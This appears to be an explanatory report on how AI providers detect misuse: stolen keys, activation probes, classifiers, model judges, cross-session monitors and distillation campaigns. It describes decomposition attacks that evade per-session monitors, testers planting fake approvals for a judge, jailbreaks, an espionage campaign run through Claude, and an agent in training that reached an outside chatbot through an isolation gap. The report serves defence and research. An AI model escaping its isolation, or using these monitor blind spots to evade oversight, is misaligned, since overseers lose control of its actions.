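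The bill is usually the slowest sign of a stolen key. Many providers set no limit on tokens and add up the charges at intervals, so a victim may learn of the theft only after very heavy use, according to Unit 42, the research and response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. KPMG describes a three-person team in Mexico that usually paid $180 a month, until thieves ran up over $82,000 in charges in 48 hours.

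A budget alert is faster than an invoice but can still be late, because it often compares spending with a monthly total. Suppose the agency sets one at 120% of its usual 120,000 calls a month, or 144,000. If the reseller starts on the first of the month, the alert comes on the fourth day, while the daily baseline would have caught the theft on the first. The quiet thief adds 9,000 calls in a month and never triggers the alert. A thief with the right permissions may also switch the alert off, which Unit 42 lists as something intruders can do with a stolen developer account.

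### Spending caps, short-lived credentials and narrow permissions

A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody is watching. With a cap of $20 a day, the team in Mexico would have lost tens of dollars instead of $82,000, provided the service enforced the cap immediately. But a thief who uses up the allowance also takes the agency's assistant offline. Brucato warned of the same problem with quotas. A cap also doesn't stop a quiet thief who stays below it. A cap works best with a baseline alert set well below it, so that someone can investigate before the service stops.

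Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen one is useful. If keys in the GTG-50014 case had expired after an hour, the thieves would have needed about 500 of them over three weeks. However, an intruder who still has access to the source of the credentials can keep collecting new ones. The credentials in AWS's teaching case were temporary, and the flawed web server would have kept supplying new ones until someone fixed it. Anthropic also describes fake AI software that stays on a victim's computer and sends each new login session to the thief.

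Narrow permissions can make a leaked key worthless for LLMjacking. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys on public websites, and that these keys also gave access to Google's Gemini models. Developers had published many of them for ordinary services such as maps. New keys were "Unrestricted" by default, so they worked with every service enabled in the project. Nobody could have run up a Gemini bill with a key limited to maps, and any attempt could have left an error for the owner to find.

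The agency's assistant needs a model, so its key must be able to call one. The agency can still limit the key to that model and to the address of its web server, which would make a copied key useless elsewhere. These limits would not stop an intruder who controls the server, because the calls would come from the permitted address with a valid key. Evidence of the intrusion would then be in the prompts, or in calls that the application has no record of sending.

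## How does a provider judge a single conversation?

Metadata alone cannot expose every fraudster or intruder, so the provider also has to judge the text of conversations. Because a large provider handles far too many conversations for people to read, it relies on automatic detectors. Detectors that use little compute can check every conversation, and detectors that use more can examine the ones flagged in that first check.

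### Rules, probes, classifiers and judges

A fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden phrases, takes the least computing power of any detector, almost none. But it matches words rather than meaning. A rule that matches "phishing" would flag the travel agency's IT manager, who wants to teach staff to spot fake e-mails, but miss a fraudster who requests a friendly hotel message asking guests to confirm their card details.

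An activation probe is a small program that uses a model's activations. The model has to compute these internal numbers anyway, so the probe adds little work. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a score for each token:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers find the weights by running conversations already labelled harmful or harmless through the model and adjusting the weights until the harmful ones score higher.

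Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on a model with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes, despite needing so little computation, performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. But a probe works only on the model it was trained for, and only the operator of the machines running that model can use it.

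A text classifier is usually a small language model, separate from the one it protects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two, one that checks prompts and one that checks the answer as the model writes it. The developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, this system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of live traffic.

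The most expensive detector is a model judge, a general-purpose language model that reads the conversation alongside a written policy and decides whether the conversation breaks it. Its operator can change the policy by rewriting the instructions, without retraining the model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that judging every conversation with a model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service.

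Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compared how well probes and judges spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines its scores for individual tokens. A linear probe that averaged them missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts, because a few harmful sentences hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A more elaborate probe, which averaged over ten tokens at a time and used the highest average, missed only 3%. Using the highest score can raise the risk of false alarms, since a long prompt offers more chances for one. One design missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

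The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged fewer harmless security questions than the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash (7% versus 14%). But it missed more of the attacks that developed over several turns (26% versus 14%) and more of those disguised within a story (42% versus 21%).

### Chaining the detectors

These differences make combining detectors useful. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold count as harmless, those above the upper threshold count as harmful, and only those in between go to the judge. When about 8% of prompts went to the judge, the combination had a lower error rate than the probe or the judge alone, although the margins of error were wide. The error rate weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. One such combination did better than the judge alone at about a fiftieth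 of the cost.

Google has used these findings to deploy misuse probes in Gemini, but the error rates above come from test sets. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report figures from live traffic. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, they ran their chain in the background on calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- A linear probe checked every exchange.
- The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier.
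- The combined score of the probe and the classifier was high enough for a refusal in 0.05% of queries.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges would therefore have ended in a refusal. This is why the probe can be oversensitive. A false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check, which the user never notices. But in a chain, the classifier cannot catch anything the probe lets through. If each stage catches 95% of harmful cases and their mistakes are unrelated, the chain catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

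The chain's classifier also reads each answer together with its prompt. An earlier system checked prompts and answers separately, and testers got past it with answers that looked harmless out of context. Reading the two together roughly halved serious breaches per attempt but took 50% more computation. Adding the probe and a more efficient classifier then cut the computation to 3.5% of the earlier system's. In about 198,000 attempts on the final system, testers found one serious breach. None found a method that got answers to all eight forbidden questions.

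The 0.05% figure counts correct and mistaken refusals together, and it doesn't show how much abuse the chain missed in live traffic. It also applies only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Kramár and colleagues argue that cyberattacks are particularly difficult because harmful requests closely resemble common requests from people defending their own systems.

### A probe for cyber misuse

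In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI address this harder subject with the Iris Cyber Probe, which they built for the company's model, Beam. Iris carries a running memory from token to token, so each score also reflects earlier parts of the conversation.

The training set contained 52,387 conversations, many of them long traces of agents at work. Just over half came from deployment, a third from an automated attacker that the team built, and the rest from outside suppliers. A language model divided the conversations into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. It then answered a series of policy questions about each chunk to label it harmful or harmless, and left it unlabelled if the answers conflicted. This produced about 1.04 million labelled chunks, 234,000 of them harmful.

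The main comparison was with Kimi K3, a general-purpose model used as a text monitor. The team set each monitor's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, then ran both monitors on new conversations.

| | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
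| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

Iris leads by 20 points at finding the harmful parts of a conversation, but by only 1.5 points at deciding whether a conversation contains any harm. Its advantage therefore matters most to a provider that wants to interrupt a conversation at the right place, rather than one that only wants a list of conversations to review.

Some of Iris's lead may also come from the labels. The same process produced the training and test labels, so Iris could learn how that process applies the policy, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions in a single call. On a separate test of isolated requests, Iris caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 75.5%, but Iris flagged about twice as many harmless ones (5.7% against 2.9%).

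Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. With Iris in place, the share of all attempts that both succeeded and escaped detection fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had developed these attacks without Iris, and an attacker that could see which attempts Iris flagged might do better.

When Beam served 64 users at once on four graphics processors, running Iris on a fifth reduced Beam's total output by 0.6%. Counting the fifth processor, output per processor fell by about 20%. Running Iris on the original four was cheaper overall, reducing output by 4.8%, but the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

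### Blocking during the call and reviewing afterwards

A detector used for blocking has to return a result while the user is waiting. In the tests of Iris, the software held back each token until the token's score arrived. This lets a provider stop an answer partway through, before the user receives the harmful part, but leaves no time for a person to review the answer.

Reviewing a conversation afterwards can be slower and more thorough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking and monitoring as separate layers of protection. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that AI agents and human reviewers work together afterwards to find users involved in cyberattacks, biological misuse or distillation. They can combine evidence from several accounts, unlike a detector confined to one conversation. OpenAI uses this review alongside the model's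 own refusals and automatic classifiers. It added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

The drawback is that the harm may be done before anyone acts. 日本時事新聞 describes an incident in September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work was stopped only after two and a half hours. Such a delay is acceptable when the evidence will support a ban, but too long when an agent is about to send stolen passwords to a stranger.

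### The harm window

Most tests of monitors give full credit for flagging a harmful conversation at any point. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also measured when the flag came. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and tested 17 monitor configurations on them.

Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one example, an agent commits to sending a phishing e-mail at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag anywhere from message 25 to message 68 counts as well timed. A flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

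In some of the transcripts, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless on their own. The table shows how four monitors, all using the language model Gemma 4, performed on these transcripts. Each figure is the monitor's best result while flagging no more than 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
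| The agent's latest message, on its own | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the tasks, using the whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, using the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that the model first extracts | 93% | 50% |

Of the four monitors, the one that judged intent flagged the largest number of harmful transcripts and had the highest overall score, an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC doesn't measure timing, and this monitor had the worst timing of the four, raising its first flag at the wrong moment five times out of six.

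Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Many came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and the intent monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent committed to anything. Counting flags up to four messages early as well timed raised the well-timed share by 14 to 27 percentage points. The table's figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. Fixing the threshold beforehand lowered the well-timed share by about 12 points on average.

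The intent monitor did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52, on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an e-mail. The harmless transcripts in this part of the benchmark contain the same hidden instructions, but the agent doesn't follow them, so a monitor that reacts to the instructions can't distinguish these transcripts from the harmful ones. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action had an AUC of 0.985, and its first flag fell inside the window 95% of the time.

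Refusals caused a similar problem. When the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have committed to harm, most of the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives, which makes sense if the purpose is to stop the agent. But a provider looking for malicious users might want these flags, since a refused request for a phishing kit is evidence about the person who made it. An early flag can also justify reviewing a conversation later, even if it doesn't justify interrupting it.

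The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and language models were also used to set where most of the windows opened. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they picked the same message in 67.5% of cases. But Iris also often mistimed its flags, on different data. In 2,828 harmful conversations, its first flag fell in the first harmful chunk 56% of the time, earlier in 10% and later in 28%. The remaining 6% were never flagged.

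### What happens when abuse is rare

When abuse is rarer, reviewers have to check more harmless conversations for each harmful one they find. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The monitor would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 500,000 harmless ones. If each flag takes five minutes to review and reviewers work eight hours a day, the provider would need about 5,200 reviewers to find those 90 cases.

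| False-positive rate | False flags a day | Correct flags | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 5,200 |
| 0.56% | 56,000 | 1 in 620 | 580 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1 in 57 | 53 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 11 |

The 0.56% row uses a measured rate. Alfano and colleagues set Iris to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in their deliberately challenging validation set. At the same setting, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users. The 5% figure therefore probably overstates false alarms in ordinary traffic, but even a 0.56% rate would require hundreds of reviewers.

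A provider can lower the rate by raising the threshold, but it will miss more abuse. The table keeps recall at 90% for simplicity. When Alfano and colleagues tightened the setting from 5% to 1%, the share of coding sessions that Iris flagged fell from 0.56% to 0.09%, but the share of harmful test conversations it caught also fell, from 94% to 80%.

A chain of detectors can reduce false flags with a smaller loss of recall. If a probe flags 500,000 harmless conversations and a judge clears 99.8% of them, 1,000 are left for people to review. This only works if the judge doesn't share the probe's mistakes. For example, both may flag a security teacher's question about a famous break-in as an attack.

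Human review reduces wrongful bans, but it cannot make up for a poor monitor. Suppose reviewers recognise every harmful conversation but wrongly confirm 2% of the false flags. If the monitor's false-positive rate were 0.01%, they would ban 20 innocent users a day along with the 90 guilty ones. At 5%, they would ban 10,000 innocent users a day along with the same 90. Without review, the provider would ban 500,000 innocent users a day at that 5% rate.

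The provider's response should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If the provider wrongly blocks an answer, the user loses that one answer and can usually rephrase the question. Wrongly banning the travel agency's key would take its assistant offline for every traveller, so the provider should have stronger evidence than a single flag before doing that.

Repeated flags are stronger evidence than a single flag, but less so for people whose work resembles abuse. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. If its mistakes were independent, a security professional who asked ten such questions a day would have an even chance of at least one false flag each day. A rule that banned users after five flags would probably remove that person within two weeks. One remedy is to verify which users are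 professionals. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has programmes that offer its more powerful cyber and life-science capabilities only to vetted experts. Once a provider has identified those users, it can apply stricter limits to everyone else without blocking as much legitimate work.

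## How is misuse found when it is split across sessions and accounts?

A detector that judges one conversation at a time can use only the evidence in that conversation. Someone who wants help with a harmful task can exploit this through decomposition, splitting the task into requests that each look harmless and combining the answers outside the service. The main defence is a stateful monitor, which has to link related requests across sessions and accounts, but the provider's records may not contain the information needed to link them.

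### Harmless pieces of a harmful task

Suppose a fraudster wants to steal passwords from the travel agency's customers. The fraudster asks for a web page with a login form in one conversation, a polite e-mail about resetting a password in another, and help putting a page online in a third. Web developers make the same requests, so nothing in the three conversations distinguishes the fraudster from a developer, and a more accurate classifier would not help.

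Splitting a task can also make models more likely to comply. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two harmful tasks, one of them phishing. On average, attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when one message contained the whole task, 26% when the parts followed one another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. The effect varied by model, and splitting made little difference for two of the nine.

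The person or program that splits the task can be much less capable than the model that does the work. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested this with 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. A small model without safeguards did no better than guessing. GPT-5 refused nearly all the questions when asked directly, and got 1.3% right. When a small model broke each question into innocuous ones for GPT-5 and combined the answers, it got 50.6% right.

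### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

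The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses and testing passwords, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms. The software kept track of the attack and combined the results from different sessions, so no instance needed the whole plan. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

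Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, and says that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, its investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Metadata also showed that the campaign was mostly automated. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, several per second. Far more data went into Claude than came out, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

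The case is good evidence that an attack can look harmless when each piece is viewed alone. But the report does not describe how the group spread its activity across accounts, so the case doesn't show how well a monitor can link accounts set up to look unrelated. A ten-day investigation is also too slow to block requests as they arrive.

### Linking requests as they arrive

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues designed a monitor that looks for such links in live traffic. It handles each new request in five steps:

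1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores how suspicious they are from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model computes an embedding of the same text, so that the system can compare requests by meaning.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of each cluster, a group of earlier requests with similar meanings. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.
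4. The cluster stores the request with its score, leaves out exact duplicates and ranks its entries by suspicion.
5. If there is enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious entries alongside the new request, and allows or refuses the request.

Step 5 happens only if the request's own score is high but not high enough for a refusal, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set threshold. For example, suppose the standard monitor refuses anything above 0.9, and a cluster needs a total of 1.5 from its top three entries. If three accounts send related requests that score 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, none comes close to a refusal, but they total 1.65, so the language model reviews them. It is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

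Comparing each new request with clusters of stored conversations is fast enough for live use. If a million stored conversations form 2,000 clusters, a new request needs only 2,000 comparisons. Regrouping all the conversations, as Anthropic's research tool Clio does at intervals, could mean comparing about half a trillion pairs, which would take too long to repeat for each request.

The design relies on the pieces of an attack resembling one another. The fraudster's three requests are about different things, but they might end up in the same cluster if they all mention the travel agency. If they have nothing in common, the system never combines the evidence from them.

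### Results on simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack program in which a weaker model splits up a hacking exercise and gives the pieces to copies of GPT-5.2. The weaker model solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but 37–40% with this help. In a first test, a standard monitor caught nearly all attacks split up within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate conversations.

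The researchers then hid the attacks among harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and the standard monitor did better on this test.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
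| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With the larger background, the stateful monitor had to refuse something in 4.3% of harmless conversations to catch 85% of attacks, compared with 9.01% for the standard monitor. The stateful monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier, though part of that improvement comes from missing fewer attacks, since the figure counts a missed attack at its full length. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests, because only the rest had to wait for the language model to review a cluster.

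Both monitors used the same model as a judge and were tested on the same kinds of traffic, so the test is good evidence that keeping information from other sessions helps. The percentages may not hold on a real service, where abuse is much rarer than one conversation in 100. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as the volume of harmless traffic grows very large.

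Simulated traffic is also a weak test of how often the monitor would link innocent people. The harmless conversations came from public collections of coding-agent and web-chat records, and few of those users were probably doing the same work as the attackers. On a real service, a class of students might all attempt the same hacking exercise in one week. The test policy prohibited such exercises and, according to the judge's instructions, can block legitimate security work.

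### Two months of attacks by testers

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion score and cluster the monitor assigned to each request, information a real attacker would not have.

The monitor had two weaknesses. Describing related tasks in different words could scatter them over neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. To address both, the revised monitor consults several related clusters at once and shows the judge only the most suspicious entries.

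The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers planted fake approvals for the judge to read. The researchers were surprised that it also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Testers tended to reuse variations of the same jailbreak after switching accounts, and the cluster gathered these variations in one place. This may be the more dependable benefit, since the monitor only has to recognise repeated attempts, not work out how different pieces fit together. But the researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

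### What should a monitor remember?

The simplest memory holds a user's most recent prompts. An attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless prompts to push the incriminating ones out. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts from a history of up to 400, and gave them to a model that judged the user as a whole.

The benefit of memory depended on which model read the prompts. Memory raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a smaller model that the researchers had trained to recognise these attacks. Filler could still cause more false alarms, because a user with hundreds of harmless prompts also has 30 that look worse than the rest.

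Another option is to keep the full log and give it to a model that can read very long texts. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests this with a new benchmark, CSTM-Bench, which contains 26 attacks, each spread over many sessions, and 28 harmless cases, half of which deliberately resemble attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the cases in three ways: by reading each session separately, by reading the full log, and by reading 50 items that a ranking program had selected as the most surprising.

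Azarafrooz also had another model rewrite the suspicious sessions to look like authorised work, while keeping details such as file names and web addresses.

| What the model reads | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | False alarms on harmless cases that resemble attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
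| The 50 selected items | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The model did better with a selection from the log than with the full log, even though the full log always fitted within its context window. In six of the rewritten attacks, it identified a session as suspicious when given that session alone, but missed the attack when given the full log. Pramod and colleagues cite a similar finding about an agent that spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were just given more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught it.

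The benchmark is so small that each attack accounts for almost four percentage points. The rewriting program kept revising sessions until they passed the single-session judge, so that judge's drop from 26 to 14 was partly a result of the test's design. The full-log reader's drop from 23 to 13 is more informative, because the program did not revise sessions to get past that reader.

Magnet, the monitor that Isak and Dressman propose, tracks what a user has obtained rather than how suspicious the requests looked. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). It ignores the user's stated reasons, which are easy to invent. Magnet then combines the sessions with a bitwise OR, so a component is marked 1 if it was present in any session.

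Here is how it would work for the fraudster, with a simplified list of four components:

| | Login page | Password e-mail | Bulk-mailing program | Web hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Combined by OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No session contains more than two of the four components, but the user now has three in total. If the monitor's threshold is 75%, it flags the user. The second e-mail doesn't change the score, because the user already had one, and a hundred harmless sessions wouldn't change it either. Unlike clustering, this method doesn't depend on the requests being similar.

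Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios that mixed attacks with ordinary chats. The first judged each session separately and caught 44.6% of attacks. The second kept the 20 most suspicious messages and caught 72.0%. The third, Magnet, caught 75.0%. About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct, similar to the other two. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping a memory across sessions. If about half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught only about five more than the second detector.

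Adding 25 copies of one session's messages, to crowd out the rest of the evidence, cut the 20-message memory's recall from 59% to 43%, but Magnet's only from 73% to 66%. With 15 copies, though, the 20-message memory had higher recall than Magnet (71% against 62%), so the results are noisy.

Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components. It also keeps every component it records, so a developer at the travel agency who builds the site's login page, writes its password e-mail and puts the site online would end up with the same row of ones and zeros as the fraudster. Randomly chosen chats rarely contain all three components, so the test probably understates how often Magnet would flag people like this developer.

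### Who receives the answers?

If the fraudster runs session 3 from a second account, each account has two of the four components and Magnet flags neither. Isak and Dressman assume an attacker uses only one user ID, and Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume the provider can trace a user's prompts to a stable account. The clustering monitor doesn't need a shared account, but it relies on similar requests being a sign of a common purpose.

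*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when these assumptions fail. For example, three accounts might separately request a login page, a password e-mail and hosting help. They may belong to three developers or to one fraudster. If the text, timing and account details are the same in both cases, any monitor that relies on those records can't tell them apart. Embeddings, suspicion scores and activations don't help, because the service computes them from the same requests.

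Blocking then has a cost that better software cannot remove. To stop a task, a monitor has to block at least one of the pieces it needs, and it will sometimes block an innocent person who wants the same piece. For an attacker who makes one attempt at each piece, Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable rate of successful attacks is:

success rate = 1 − B/D

B is the expected number of innocent requests that the monitor blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In one example, 91 tasks need 365 pieces in total, each requested by one innocent user. The monitor has to block one piece per task to stop them all, so D is 91, or about 25% of the innocent requests. If it blocks half as many, half of the attacks succeed.

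A monitor can do better if innocent users keep returning under familiar accounts, because it can then apply stricter rules to new ones. In the most favourable case that Sun and colleagues calculated, the monitor stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8% of innocent requests for the same pieces. But if the attacker could try each piece twice, 37% of attacks succeeded.

Sun and colleagues also tested existing designs on 91 hacking-related tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. Each monitor could block at most 1% of the innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within these limits, their adaptation of the clustering monitor blocked nothing. *TwinGate* (2026), which some of the same researchers had developed for traffic that a provider can't trace to users, also blocked nothing.

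They then gave one monitor perfect information about which piece each request would provide. With a single memory for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the innocent requests for the same pieces. With a separate memory for each account, it blocked no innocent requests but missed every attacker who used new accounts. Only a hypothetical monitor that could identify who received the answers stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

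These tests are deliberately difficult. Language models wrote the innocent requests to ask for exactly what the attackers needed, with at least ten for each piece. The test of the clustering monitor was probably too easy, because its harmless users were mostly asking for other things. Real traffic may lie between the two, but public data can't show where, because it doesn't record which users share their answers.

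### When innocent users look connected

Many innocent people send similar requests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) gives the examples of a homework deadline, which sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. A monitor that searches for coordinated groups will find these groups too, and there are statistical limits on how well it can tell them from a campaign.

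Treating each account as one person can also be a mistake. A coding-assistant company may send thousands of end users' requests under one API key. If Magnet combined everything under that key, it would count one user's login page and another's password email towards the same attack. An accurate ID for each end user would prevent this.

Evidence from outside the conversations can make links between sessions and accounts more reliable. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details, device characteristics and network addresses, which are harder to vary than user IDs. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that identity checks and payment requirements make each new account more expensive for an attacker. But a whole university may share a network address, and stricter identity checks burden legitimate users and reduce their privacy.

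The clustering monitor blocks only the current request, whereas the monitor that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested blocks the user from then on. Similar wording alone is weak grounds for banning a user, because part of the evidence comes from what strangers typed. Before banning a group of accounts, a provider should have evidence beyond the content of the requests that links them, such as a shared payment card.

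## How are campaigns to copy a model detected?

The fraudster in the earlier example needed three requests to prepare a phishing attack. Anthropic has counted between 150,000 and 151 million exchanges (prompts with their responses) in individual campaigns to copy its models, and it is hard to make that many requests without leaving a pattern. The hard part of detection is showing that thousands of accounts are part of the same campaign, and then who runs them.

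### What the copier collects

In distillation, developers collect answers from a strong "teacher" model and train a weaker "student" to reproduce them. The student reads each prompt and assigns a probability to every token of the teacher's answer. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that the student assigned to the teacher's first token, p₂ is the probability it assigned to the second, and so on. The loss is zero only if the student assigned a probability of 1 to every token. An answer of "42" gives the student a token or two to learn from, while a 500-token worked solution gives it 500. This helps explain why many campaigns try to obtain the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

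Campaigns can also use the model they are copying as a grader. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a scoring guide so that the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

AI companies sometimes authorise the distillation of their models, for example to adapt one to the life sciences. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes such uses from copying that may reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when someone copies a model's capabilities secretly, in bulk and without permission. Authorised and illicit distillation use the same training method. Usage records can show the scale of the copying and some of the concealment, but whether the collector had permission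 depends on a contract.

### One prompt, and ten thousand like it

Anthropic gives an example prompt, similar to those it saw in the campaigns, in which the user tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". The prompt contains nothing that a classifier trained to spot dangerous content would flag, and the travel agency could send the same text to find out why bookings fall in March.

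The pattern appeared when variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. Volume and repetition are much weaker evidence within a single account. The travel agency's assistant makes 4,000 calls a day, all with the same system prompt and almost all about flights. Hundreds of supposedly unrelated customers using the same template is harder to explain, although a popular tutorial or free programming tool can spread one prompt among thousands of strangers.

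Anthropic also looks for requests concentrated on what is most useful for training a model, such as coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to every request so that Claude would write out its reasoning before the answer. An investigator who finds such an instruction in one account can easily search for it in others.

Preparations for a campaign can leave traces too. One lab sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Such a burst gives the provider a chance to act before most of the loss, as do the failed calls thieves make when testing a stolen key.

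The timing of requests can also help reveal a campaign. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent synchronised traffic. It took this as a sign of load balancing, in which software spreads requests over many accounts to get more answers and attract less attention.

Repeated matches in when two accounts start work can be evidence that they are connected, but a few matches can be chance. Suppose a service has a million accounts, and each makes its first call of the day at a random minute in a ten-hour window. Any two accounts will start in the same minute on about one day in 600. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 1.4 million pairs would match on two days running by chance. The number expected to match by chance on five days running is only 0.006, so a pair that does is almost certainly connected. Real customers are less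 random, because many schedule jobs for midnight or nine o'clock. A monitor that ignored this would wrongly link thousands of unrelated accounts.

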